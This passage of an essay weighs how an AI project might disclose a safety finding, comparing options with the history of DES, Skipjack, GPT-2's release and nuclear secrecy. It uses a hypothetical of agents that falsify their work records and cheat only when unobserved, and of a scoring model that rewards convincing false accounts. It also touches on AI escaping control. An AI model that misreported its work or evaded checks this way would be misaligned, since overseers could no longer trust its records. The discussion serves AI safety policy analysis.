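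| Full release | Everything, to everyone | Anyone whose developer uses the remedy | The AES contest supports it. The master-key flaw warns against it when repairs are slow. |

Releasing only the finished agent would differ from publishing DES. Anyone could build DES from the published standard, but others could build this agent only if the project published its weights, which are the capability it wants to withhold. The project could instead run the agent on its own computers and sell access, which would be closer to Skipjack, the cipher whose algorithm NSA at first kept secret. Customers would get more honest records, but agents from other developers would still falsify theirs. Customers would also have trouble checking that the records were honest, because an agent that cheated only when it expected nobody to look could pass their tests.

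Publishing the method without the evidence would be a poor choice. A rival that tried the checkpoints would soon notice that training had become cheaper. A well-meaning developer might let the second model see the finished work, thinking this would make its scores more accurate. The second model might then reward any record that explained a success convincingly, whether or not it was true. Only the project's unpublished tests would show why the second model should not see the finished work.

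If the project published only the evidence, other developers could test their own agents and customers would know to be careful. A rival would learn that agents can work for weeks and that a remedy exists. It might try scoring the records early on, since the idea is fairly obvious. But it would get much less help than attackers got from the SHA correction, which identified the exact operation NSA had changed.

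A delay would help only while rivals couldn't find the remedy themselves. When OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious actor could build one too. The DES secret lasted about 16 years, but AI developers now often match one another within months. The project could publish a cryptographic digest of its full report, as Anthropic did for flaws it had found but not published, and name a release date. The date could help prevent needless secrecy, since GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for about 20 years after outsiders had published the mathematics.

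The project could also tell only the developers already training such agents, and perhaps a government testing institute. This would protect many people quickly, though each new recipient would make a leak more likely. Including a rival government would be harder to justify. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1960s. It could do this because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The checkpoints are different because explaining them would also reveal how to train agents more cheaply.

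Full release would reach small developers who would never be on a list of vetted parties, and it would let outsiders find cases where the remedy fails. It would also halve the cost of this training for everyone. For this finding, the project should probably publish the evidence immediately, give the remedy to developers already training such agents, and set a date for publishing the rest. If the checkpoints did not make training cheaper, the project would have little reason to withhold them.

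### How far the analogy with ciphers holds

A bank could use DES without knowing why its S-boxes resisted differential cryptanalysis. A safety method is harder to use without knowing why it works, because another developer has to apply it to a different model, where it may fail for reasons that only the original researchers understand.

Ciphers had this problem too, but it affected designers rather than users. The designer of GDES borrowed the hardened part of DES without knowing what its strength depended on, and the result was easy to break. A customer using a finished AI model is in much the same position as the bank, while a developer borrowing a safety method is in the position of the GDES designer. Some methods do work on other models, such as the repairs that Anthropic's agents found, which still worked on larger models. But a developer who knows only that a method has worked before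 can't tell where it will stop working.

IBM could also calculate how S-8 lowered the probability of the best characteristic, whereas AI researchers often find that a training method works before anyone can explain why. A secret project might therefore have test results but no explanation of why its method works. If it withheld the results, outsiders would have nothing to judge the method by.

A larger difference between the two cases is that NSA lost intelligence whenever a foreign government adopted a better cipher, whereas everyone may benefit if a rival's AI is less likely to escape control. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld nuclear results before the Manhattan Project began. German scientists mismeasured graphite and wrongly concluded that it was a poor moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons to sustain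 the chain reaction. Germany's enemies gained from that mistake, but if a rival wrongly concluded that its AI was safe, a resulting accident could harm other countries as well.

This argument is weaker when alignment means doing what the user intends, as it did in OpenAI's work on human feedback. The user might be a hostile army, which could do more with AI it trusted than with AI it was afraid to use. Hinton's prediction about sharing was about methods for preventing a takeover by AI, which may differ from methods that make AI serve its user more reliably. The checkpoints in the invented example do both, because agents that keep honest records are also better at designing weapons.

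Sharing a safety method can also increase the total danger by encouraging deployment. Suppose a rival would deploy ten AI systems, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure, so the expected number of failures is one. If the shared method halves each system's chance of failure but reassures the rival enough to deploy 30, the expected number rises to 1.5. This can happen only if worries about safety were holding the rival back. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, sharing the method would mostly make their systems safer.

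The rule of publishing safety but withholding capability is also hard to follow because a safety case often depends on what a system can't do. A project might argue that its model is safe because it can't copy itself to another computer. Publishing that argument reveals an upper limit on the model's abilities, and publishing an urgent need for stronger safeguards suggests a lower limit. Boak gave the same reason for NSA's refusal to say whether it could break DES. Kokotajlo would avoid the problem by publishing the capability scores too. He argues that this would mostly tell China things it would already know from spying, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He also argues that the reasoning in a safety case wouldn't help China build AI faster.

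His reply is strongest when the adversary is a country with excellent spies. Smaller companies and criminal groups can't spy as well, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers. But a capability score is much less useful to a weak group than code or weights, so this objection is stronger against publishing the system than against publishing the safety case.

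Kokotajlo favours openness mainly because a few dozen people might otherwise have to decide whether an extremely powerful system was safe. He guesses that his measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The history of DES gives his argument some support, since IBM and NSA either missed linear cryptanalysis or failed to protect DES fully against it. It also suggests that outsiders need more than the finished product, since Shamir's discovery of the imbalance in S-box 5 led to no attack for eight years. Outside researchers with access to an AI model might be just as slow to interpret odd behaviour if they didn't know which failures its developers had tried to prevent.
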